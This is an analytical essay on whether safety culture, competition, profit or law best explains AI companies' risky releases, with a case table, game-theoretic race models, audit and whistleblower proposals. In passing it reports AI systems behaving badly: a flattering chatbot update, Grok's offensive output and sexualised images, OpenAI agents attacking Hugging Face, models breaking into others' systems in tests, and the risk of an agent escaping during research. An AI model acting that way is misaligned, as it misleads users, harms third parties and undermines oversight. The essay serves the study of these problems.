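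There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety policy influenced others. Within months of its first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies, and California, New York and the EU have since begun to require them. But the blogger Dubach suggests in *Two Anthropics* that large developers facing similar regulatory pressure might have written much the same documents anyway. Publishing a framework is also one of the easier things a company can do for safety. The evidence would be stronger if a rival had delayed a profitable model because Anthropic had delayed one first.

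Even a careful new AI company adds some risk of catastrophe, which weakens the case for founding one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so that the chance of at least one is 19%. If a more careful company with a 4% risk joins them and the other two carry on as before, the total rises to 22%. To bring it back to 19%, the newcomer's example would have to cut each rival's risk to about 8%, and if its competition makes them hurry, the total rises further. The case is much stronger if the careful company replaces a reckless one, which would bring the total down to about 14%, but Anthropic has not so far replaced OpenAI.

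The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira raised a different worry in a debate described in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). He accepted that Anthropic's employees are sincere, but argued that their example makes it look acceptable for anybody to build powerful AI systems. If people who are so frightened of AI are building it, an investor or a politician may reasonably conclude that it can't be that bad.

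Sincere belief in a company's mission can also make racing easier to justify. NDTV's columnist notes that Anthropic defends its work on self-improving AI by saying it must stay ahead of the "least cautious actors". A former employee quoted in The Week said many colleagues think it "responsible" for the company to gain more power because they believe they are building AI for the good of humanity. This reasoning could justify almost any acceleration, as long as a less cautious competitor is also racing. OpenAI's staff have used a similar argument about their own rivals.

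Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. He compared AI's recent progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200, and said that Anthropic might choose to drive at 90, which is still 50% faster than before. Unlike the 2023 promise, this commitment includes no stated condition under which the company would stop.

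The policy change in February is also some evidence against the race to the top. If rivals had been catching up on safety as fast as on capability, a promise to pause would have become easier to keep. Anthropic's review found that other companies had adopted similar frameworks, but that its thresholds had not produced the agreement about risks it had hoped for. Anthropic loosened its promise and stayed at the front, though it could have taken these findings as a reason to doubt whether staying there was doing enough good.

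## Culture against competition, money and law

In most of the main cases, somebody at the company warned of the danger and somebody with more authority went ahead anyway.

| Case | Warning, and from whom | Who went ahead | Stated reason | Rival's launch near? | What changed afterwards | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook in Myanmar, to 2017 | Civil society groups, Facebook's security team | Senior executives, according to Wynn-Williams | Managers had not understood the situation | None known | Managers admitted they should have acted sooner | Indifference, though less certain |
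| Meta's chatbots and minors, 2024–25 | Heads of child safety | Zuckerberg, according to staff | Users' freedom of choice | None known | Meta deleted its rules on romance with children and suspended teenagers' access to AI characters | Indifference |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, 2022–23 | Ethics staff, users in India | Nadella and other executives | Microsoft could fix problems later | Yes, ChatGPT | A limit of five turns; Microsoft closed its ethics team | A commercial opportunity and a belief in speed |
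| Google's Bard, 2023 | Two reviewers, many employees | Senior leaders | Bard was an "experiment" | Yes, ChatGPT | Little at first; a restricted launch for Argon in 2026 | Competitive pressure |
| Tests of GPT-4o, 2024 | Staff who found a week too short | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI had not cut corners | Yes, Google's conference | A committee of directors that can delay releases | Pressure, on a date OpenAI chose |
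| OpenAI's flattering update, 2025 | Expert testers, perhaps vaguely | Unnamed managers | Users liked it | None known | Testers' doubts can block a launch | Honest error, with a measure close to revenue |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, 2025 | Two earlier incidents | Nobody identified | Old code | None known | xAI removed the code | Careless error that followed the owner's taste |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | Safety staff at X | Management, probably including Musk | Users had tricked Grok | None known | A partial block after two weeks | Tolerated risk |
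| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | An internal team, then a security alert | On-call staff | The test did not need to stop | None known | A rule to pause after unexplained alerts | Error and divided information |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, 2026 | None known | Nobody | A mistake in the test set-up | None known | A pause in outside tests; a review by METR | Honest error |

Only three of these ten cases were close in time to a rival's launch. But competition can also make a company hurry for months when no particular launch is expected, and executives' messages about rivals may never have become public. The lack of nearby launches in the other seven cases is therefore weak evidence that competition did not matter.

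### The race as a mathematical model

Competition could make companies careless even if they all had excellent cultures. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this might happen, using a model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill at building AI, c, is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

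Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's, and all of them choose the same level of safety, s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than a rival winning, so its expected payoff rises by εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), and no team then wants to change its safety level. If µ/(en) is above 1, every team takes full precautions.

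With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, s is 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.75, the chance falls to 33%, and at 0.5 it reaches zero. More teams raise the risk, and five with full enmity would have an 80% chance of disaster. A higher µ makes the race safer because skill matters more and cutting corners gains a team less. At µ = 2, even two teams with full enmity would take full precautions.

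Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know more. A team that knows it is weak has a clear reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. For two teams and µ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
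| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

AI companies know a good deal about their own models and can try their rivals' products, so the lower two rows are probably more realistic. In those rows, lower enmity still reduces the danger but no longer removes it.

Enmity between companies is partly commercial, because a company that would lose its customers to the winner has reason to mind losing, whatever it thinks of its rivals. But it also depends on whether their leaders trust each other. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, quotes a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious". Altman had accused Anthropic of "doublespeak", and the two men refused to hold hands for a group photograph at a summit. Their companies had still sometimes tested each other's models before release, so some cooperation can survive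 personal dislike.

Fear of AI can increase enmity. People who don't trust a rival to handle AI, as Anthropic's founders didn't trust OpenAI, will see the rival's victory as close to a disaster. In the model, that makes it rational to take more risks to win. A company full of conscientious people could therefore race harder than one whose staff only want to be paid.

The model therefore includes some of culture's influence, but it leaves out much of what culture does because it treats each team as a single mind, with no information passing between people. In a real company, the chief executive may never hear about a danger, or may not want to, and the company may then take fewer precautions than its own interests require. The model also covers only disasters in which the winner loses everything it hoped to gain. In most of the ten cases, other people bore more of the harm than the company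 did, so the company might have skimped on safety even without rivals.

### Newer models and an experiment

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect powerful AI to do more harm than good on average. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. If that is right, an executive who warns about AI while building it may not be a hypocrite.

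Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds companies up. In Gan's scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If the companies instead followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. These numbers are illustrative, and the 75% comes from another group's scenario.

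A company in this model weighs each extra month of delay against the reduction in hazard, a measure of risk that adds up over time. A racing company accepts a month's delay only if that cuts the total hazard by about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience for profits, 0.005 from each company counting only a third of the hazard it creates, and 0.075 from competition for the market. Under a common rule, a cut of only 0.0025 would be enough to justify the delay.

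Gan chose the 0.075, which sets how much an early arrival helps a company win, so that the companies in the model would put half of their computing power into research, as the scenario assumes. Because he did not measure it, the result is weaker evidence for competition than it may appear. Impatience and shared risk alone could not explain such a fast race, so he attributed the rest to the contest. If companies raced because their founders and staff valued speed for its own sake, this method would still attribute the difference to competition.

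The models differ on whether one careful company can slow the others. According to UChicago News, a company that credibly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down. In Gan's model, rivals may instead speed up, depending on how large the winner's prize is compared with what every company keeps if it survives. In his main scenario, rivals do slow down if one company holds back a great deal, but only partially. Anthropic's hope of leading by example therefore depends on facts about the market that nobody has established.

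*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives trust a larger role. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily, and both are in danger whenever the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of that research. The firms race if the danger is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome can be stable under the same profits and risks. The result could then depend on what each firm expects of the other, and those expectations come partly from how the companies have treated each other before.

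In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance makes a race safer, but the teams in their model choose their precautions only once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to check whether their rival is still holding back. AI companies release systems repeatedly and watch one another closely, so their situation is probably closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

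Some evidence also comes from an experimental race game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half steps for a larger immediate payoff. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize but risked losing everything. That risk grew with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

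Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Looking for other patterns afterwards, the researchers found that people tended to copy an opponent's unsafe move. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of the player choosing the unsafe option in the next round were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also took more risks. But those who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more of them later, so disposition seems to have mattered as well as pressure.

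All the pairs competed under the same rules, so the experiment does not show what people would have done without a rival. The players also risked only their own winnings. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the same kind of race and used more extreme strategies than people did. Players' strategies evidently differ even when their incentives are identical.

### Companies that behaved differently

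Competition does not seem to explain everything, because companies in the same market behave quite differently. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the same promises, using what each had published by the end of 2024. The average was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

This is weaker evidence for culture than the spread suggests. Apple had signed only that July, a year after OpenAI, and some of the promises hardly suited companies that mainly use other companies' models. The researchers also deliberately ignored leaks and press reports, so a company could rank well by publishing documents even if it was bad at listening to its staff. OpenAI came first for a period that included its week of tests for GPT-4o and its threats to former employees' shares.

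Differences in law explain little of the variation among the main developers, because these companies answer to much the same American and European rules. Law better explains which harms they all tend to neglect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that much of the damage falls on other people. Its example is an AI system that makes fake intimate images, which cause victims psychological and social harm. xAI could ignore that harm for longer than it could have ignored a fault that exposed its customers to theft.

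What a company sells seems to matter more. Goldman attributes part of Anthropic's rapid growth to demand for its coding models. Programmers want code that works, and Anthropic gains little if a teenager talks to Claude for another hour. Meta, xAI and OpenAI had more to gain from users who kept coming back to chat, and all three had trouble with overly agreeable chatbots. Anthropic's better record with teenagers may be due as much to the kind of customers it has as to its values.

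Ownership helps explain who made the final decisions. Musk could overrule almost anyone at xAI, and Meta's staff treated parental controls as Zuckerberg's decision. But ownership does not explain what an owner will decide. Zuckerberg refused to give parents a way to turn off the chatbots, yet he held back the agent Muse for months. He ran the same company under much the same laws in both cases, so the difference was probably in how many customers Meta could lose over each product.

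Competition, money and law leave more for culture to explain in how companies treat people who bring bad news. OpenAI made former employees' shares conditional on their silence, Google banned some of its researchers from ever criticising it, and Anthropic promised not to use agreements that ban criticism to suppress safety concerns. No rival's launch forced any of these choices. The companies also differed in how quickly they disclosed that their models had broken into other people's systems. Anthropic has a commercial reason to be open, however, because it presents itself as the careful company and would lose more from a cover-up.

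### Companies that grew alike

The companies' promises are better evidence of competition's influence, since they have become more alike even where founders and staff had different beliefs. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mention rivals' models when they describe how they judge risk. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, they may decide to lower their own. This closely resembles the process Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others. GovAI examined what the companies allow themselves to do, so its findings don't prove that any of them has lowered its safeguards for this reason.

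Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes Anthropic's weaker promise to pause as part of the same pattern and notes that Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis has warned about "race conditions". Goldman adds that OpenAI removed its explicit ban on military uses in 2024. Anthropic is the most telling case because its founders had chosen safety-minded staff and written the promise themselves. If competition could change that company's policy, a good culture offers limited protection.

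Money may have the same effect even without a particular rival. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a company founded for safety has to act like one that maximises profit, or lose access to the resources it needs to stay at the frontier. This seems true of companies that insist on staying there, though doing so is a choice.

Companies can also behave alike for reasons other than competition. These companies hire from one another, use some of the same suppliers and face some of the same regulators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five of them published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The law evidently made the companies more alike, at least on paper, though the Institute thinks the frameworks have "weak teeth". The frameworks sometimes lack numerical limits,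 independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

Competition does not always push companies towards haste either. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, was that market forces will make firms release models they know to be harmful. Another was that developers will try to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island accident because of the public and regulatory backlash. Google restricted Argon months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, so companies can also imitate each other's caution.

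How much pressure executives feel also depends on what they believe about competition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the idea that racing is in a state's own interest, partly because it makes the other side more likely to race. Companies could be making the same mistake. In 2023 a Microsoft executive thought that even a few weeks' lead might decide who won. Yet Google opened Bard to the public nearly four months after ChatGPT appeared and was still among the leading developers in 2026. Executives who overestimate how much they would lose by waiting will feel more pressure than the market puts on them, and whether anyone can tell them they are wrong depends on the company's culture.

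An unusually careful company may make little difference if others carry on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, as in the unilateralist's curse. So for catastrophic risks, the culture of the least careful company could matter more than that of the average company.

Asking what percentage of the blame belongs to culture is probably a mistake. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that accidents come from several causes acting together, and Gan's calculation shows that each cause's percentage then depends on which one is removed first. Competition for the market accounts for 91% of the extra risk from racing if he removes it first, but only 39% if he first makes each company count all the hazard it creates. Culture and competition could overlap in the same way. Google would probably have held back its chatbot in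 early 2023 if ChatGPT had not existed, and it might also have done so if its reviewers had been able to veto the release. Either change could have been enough, so all of the blame could be assigned to either cause.

It is more useful to ask what would have changed a particular decision. A slower market would most likely have changed the decision on Bard. The decision on Meta's parental controls would most likely have changed under a different chief executive, or under a law that made the current one pay for the harm. Less competition would probably not have improved either company's hacking tests much, unless it had also given the staff more time to check them.

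### Who talks, and which decisions become public

Much of the evidence about culture comes from former employees. They are probably more critical than those who remain, because the most worried staff are the most likely to leave. Calvin French-Owen left contented and wrote an essay, but few others like him do. Staff who stay are also biased, since they may own valuable shares or need the job. Former employees can still be good witnesses to a particular meeting or message, but they are much less reliable about how often such things happened.

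Failures also attract more attention than launches that a company quietly cancels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff at each of two companies write 100 memos warning about a product. The careful company delays or changes the product in response to 60 of them, and the careless one ignores them all. If one in 20 ignored warnings leads to a scandal, the public will hear about two scandals at the careful company and five at the careless one. Reporters will find an ignored memo behind every scandal at both companies. We therefore can't infer much about how often companies listen from the number of ignored warnings among the ten cases.

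Companies can fill gaps in the public record by describing launches they stopped, but they have an obvious reason to choose flattering examples. Outsiders know about Muse and GPT-6.1 Astra because Meta and OpenAI told them. The missing cases are mostly small, such as a tester who asked for another week and got it. These would be the best evidence of a healthy culture, but they aren't very newsworthy.

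A third problem is that people often infer a bad culture from the harm it is meant to explain, which is circular. Episodes in which nothing terrible followed help avoid this. Google's reviewers lost their say over Bard, although nobody is known to have died from its advice, and OpenAI's exit agreements were objectionable whether or not they hid a danger. Records written before the harm, like the emails from Meta's child safety staff, also avoid the problem.

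An explanation based on culture should name a result that would count against it, or it can't be refuted. In the discussion below *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, one commenter warned that when a study finds no sign of a mechanism, a critic can always say that the real one is more indirect. If employees who objected to launches kept their influence and changed launch dates about as often at xAI as at Anthropic, it would be hard to argue that culture explained the difference in how the two companies release AI systems.

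Incidents can also change a company's culture, as injuries do in factories. OpenAI gave testers' impressions more weight after an update made its model flatter users, so an observer who arrived that summer might have thought the company more careful than it had been in April. Memories also change once the outcome is known. About six months after OpenAI gave its own, vaguer account, people told *The New York Times* that the testers' doubts had been specific. By then everyone knew what had been wrong with the model, which can make earlier doubts seem much clearer than they were.

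## Whether a safety culture can be measured or changed

Researchers could study culture at nuclear plants because they had staff surveys and inspection records. Outsiders grading AI companies have had to rely mainly on documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, three of which concern culture. On each criterion, a framework got 0% if it never mentioned the subject and 100% if it covered the subject in exemplary detail. Frameworks lost marks for vague phrases such as "may consider".

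Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 each scored 50% on leaders' commitment to managing risk, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture, meaning whether staff think about danger in their daily work. The chipmaker Nvidia scored highest on this, at 75%, because its framework describes safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic and G42 scored 90% on speaking up, since both offer anonymous reporting. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but includes no promise to protect people from retaliation. SaferAI discloses that it had helped write G42's framework.

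xAI scored 75% on speaking up. But one of its former employees described surviving there by "shutting up", and Devin Kim claims he lost his job for his warnings. If those accounts are even roughly right, the score tells a tester nothing about what would happen to her. The researchers acknowledge that a company with good habits and thin paperwork could score below one with the reverse. Improving a score is also cheap. On governance as a whole the median was 20%, but a company that copied the best passages from the other eleven would have scored about 75%, and a competent lawyer could probably do that in a week.

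The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on evidence beyond companies' frameworks, including press reports and how each company had treated whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

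These grades fit the companies' known conduct much better than the SaferAI scores do, partly because the reviewers read about the same scandals as everyone else. The index is therefore not independent confirmation. The Institute also campaigns on the dangers of AI, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The Institute admits that by focusing on practices it can document, it may undervalue safety culture.

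Neither assessment surveyed staff. The Institute sent its 35 questions to the companies themselves, and five of the nine answered. Neither assessment reports results from a validated safety-climate questionnaire like the one the nuclear industry used, though a company may have run one privately. xAI's framework raises the possibility of surveying employees, but about their views on future developments in AI.

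It is easier to find out who can stop a launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can decide without it, and the board of directors can reverse their decision. The Institute's reviewers could not tell which body at Google, if any, could halt a release against the executives' wishes, and they noted that Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. These facts partly address Silbey's complaint that talk of culture distracts from authority, though they don't measure anybody's attitude.

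### Europe's rule about risk culture

Developers of the most advanced AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code commits them to "promote a healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of what would indicate one.

Leaders should set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework to staff. The company should allow "clear communication and challenge of decisions" about serious risks, and give the people who assess those risks enough independence and the right incentives. Anonymous surveys should find that staff are "comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know where to take them and understand the framework. Internal reporting channels should be "actively used" and reports "acted upon appropriately". The company should tell workers about its whistleblower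 policy every year and not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about such risks and reasonably believes it to be true.

The indicator about reporting channels is good because it counts a lack of reports as a bad sign, which Edmondson's hospital study suggests it may be. But the seven indicators are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company could point to its annual email about whistleblowing and say little about the rest.

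Surveys can also become a formality, especially if a company reports only the average score. Suppose 940 employees who never test models rate their freedom to raise concerns at 6 out of 7, and 60 testers rate theirs at 2. The average is 5.76, which looks excellent. A useful survey would report the testers' answers separately and ask about events, such as when somebody last delayed a launch and what happened to them afterwards. Staff who own shares might still flatter their employer if they expected the results to be published, so it may be better for a regulator to collect the answers in confidence.

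Another measure in the same chapter may prove more useful than the one on culture. It requires a company's management to oversee whether the people responsible for serious risks get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. For example, an official who asked how many chips OpenAI's superalignment team had received would have learned more about the company's priorities than from most questionnaires.

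The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They have had little time to change anything. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it must show by other means that it complies with the law.

### Protecting people who report danger

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is meant to make it safer for employees to report problems. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their own superiors about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If a dismissed employee shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel,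 send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their directors and officers every quarter.

The quarterly reports could help in a bureaucratic company, where warnings get lost before they reach executives. They would have helped less at Meta, where the warnings about chatbots seem to have reached Zuckerberg. Anonymity also gives little protection in a safety team as small as xAI's was in 2025, where managers could soon have worked out who said what.

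SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrow. They cover only employees whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents, and the law defines a catastrophic danger as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The tester who found that a chatbot teaches teenagers to hide an eating disorder would probably have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. Private evaluators such as METR are not on SB 53's list of recipients, so the law would not protect an employee who took her concerns to one, even if the evaluator understood them better than anybody in the attorney general's office.

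A company also has to act on a report once it reaches the right person. The Future of Life Institute found that even the best companies scored at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that their reporting systems work. A company could therefore receive a warning and send monthly updates about its investigation for a year without changing anything.

### Auditors and resident evaluators

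Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires independent audits. The Institute's reviewers welcomed it but warned that audits will matter only if the state enforces them rigorously. Managers might follow their company's own rules if they know an auditor could discover violations.

There is good evidence that how well an audit measures and changes a company's conduct depends on who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and checked their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully,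 and the factories then polluted less. Judging an AI company's conduct is harder than measuring pollution, so its auditor would have more room to be lenient.

The White House accord of September 2026 seems closer to the old Gujarat system. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, which gave them four weeks to find one. They also said they aimed to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

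The value of an audit also depends on what the auditor checks. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic committed to roughly annual outside reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, an auditor could confirm that the tester's memo went to the correct committee, even if the committee met after the launch.

Auditors could assess culture by choosing past warnings at random, finding out what happened to each one and speaking privately to the person who wrote it. Random choice would avoid the bias towards scandals in the public cases. Ten warnings would be enough to identify a very bad company. If it ignored 40% of warnings, the chance that all ten had received a proper answer would be 0.6^10, or less than 1%. If it ignored 10%, that chance would be 35%, so auditors would need about thirty warnings to be fairly sure of finding an ignored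 one. If people had stopped writing warnings, auditors would have nothing to sample and would have to learn why from interviews.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. A resident evaluator can see what happens on the day of an alert and examine a model before the company's own staff begin to use it. The Institute found that outsiders had finished testing one of OpenAI's models only after it had been broadly used inside the company for a period, which is too late if the danger is that an agent escapes during research.

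Nuclear regulators have long done something similar. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every American plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. Those inspectors work for the government, whereas an evaluator who depends on a company's invitation has reason to be tactful. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI studied promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Evaluators also learn from conversations with staff, who may be more guarded since OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had been METR's technical contact. A draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They would not need an invitation, but the government would have to find people who were good enough.

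### Learning from airlines and repair shops

David Robinson wanted AI companies to hire safety experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Newcomers can notice assumptions that insiders no longer see, and these experts know methods for changing how people behave.

In the 1970s several airliners crashed after junior crew members had noticed a problem but not pressed the captain about it. Airlines began training crews to challenge one another, and captains to listen. Studies of this training have found that it improves attitudes and behaviour in simulators. Its effect on crashes is much harder to prove because crashes are rare, and anyone who tried to show that an AI company had become safer would face the same difficulty.

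A better test came from *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002). The psychologist Dov Zohar regularly asked workers at an industrial maintenance centre how often their supervisors had talked to them about safety, and gave the results each week to some of the supervisors and their managers. The supervisors who received the results began to talk about safety more often, and in their groups minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and safety-climate scores rose. The other supervisors did not change. So a company can change at least the local safety climate fairly quickly by measuring what managers do and showing the results to their bosses.

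This would probably be harder at an AI company. A supervisor can see at a glance whether a worker is wearing earplugs, but not whether a tester has thought about users unlike herself. Drills prepare people best for dangers somebody has already imagined. Executives could also hire an expert from a nuclear plant and mention the hire in interviews, but leave the expert out of the meeting where they set the launch date.

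### Pressure from staff

Employees have sometimes tried to change their companies. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI did not yet involve breaking any law. They asked companies to drop agreements that ban criticism about risks and to support open criticism. They also wanted an anonymous channel for reporting concerns to directors, regulators and an independent body, and protection for people who go public after every other route has failed.

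SB 53's anonymous channel and Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement agreements resemble parts of the first two requests. The letter may have helped bring them about, but the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements had made the problem widely known less than three weeks before the letter appeared. The request about going public is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves whether the other routes had failed.

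A second letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), called for coordination on the speed of AI development, which no company could achieve alone. Its signatories included senior people at Anthropic. Dario Amodei made a similar case in September, but by then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned, so it is hard to say how much the letter influenced him.

Wiblin thinks this kind of pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for a modest effort. He argues that many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and that executives fear staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit talented people. He wants employees to object loudly and sometimes to resign, and he wants journalists and experts to explain what the companies are doing wrong. Events may move too fast to wait for legislation. Wiblin works for an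 organisation that gives career advice, so he may be inclined to think where talented people choose to work matters a great deal.

The record partly supports him. OpenAI and Google both retreated within days after the public learned how they had kept former employees quiet, but both gave up little by doing so. Google kept its Pentagon contract despite the staff petition. Anthropic offered to revise its draft bill, but as far as Wiblin could tell, the revision would not let states halt a model. Companies seem much more willing to change how they treat staff than to change what they sell or who has the power to stop them.

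Staff can also push in the wrong direction. OpenAI's employees used the threat to resign against the board in November 2023. If selective hiring and departures leave a company with people who worry less about safety, its executives will have less reason to fear a revolt over it. The threat to resign may also weaken as AI does more of the research.

### Rules and liability

Some critics would rather rely on rules than on attitudes, since a rule can work on people who don't care about safety if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Meta's safety staff could not persuade Zuckerberg to approve parental controls on chatbots, but the states obtained default time limits on its social networks by suing. The products were different, but the comparison still favours lawsuits over internal persuasion.

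The cost has to be large, however. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach of a company's own framework, and Meta took in that much revenue in less than three minutes, on average, in 2025. The SAFE AI Act would go much further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and by letting the government block a release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three federal bills pending in early December 2026. Their main complaint is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

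Liability makes a company take harm to other people into account, which was missing from Kovarik's story of the responsible employees. It works best for harms that victims can trace and the company can afford. It is weaker for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it has and there might be nobody left to sue.

Rules also depend on people who will report violations. OpenAI's responders on 27 June could not have learned from any statute what the agents on the message board were about to do, so someone had to be curious enough to look and confident enough to stop the test.

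Liability could even discourage the warnings that a good culture depends on. Emails from Meta's child safety staff became evidence against the company, and a cautious lawyer elsewhere might conclude that testers should raise such matters by phone. To reduce this risk, the EU's code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". American aviation offers more protection, because pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the regulator will usually waive the penalty. The designers of a similar system for AI would have to decide whether an injured teenager's lawyer could read the reports. Giving the lawyer access would lead fewer people to write them, but without it the family might never learn what the company had known.
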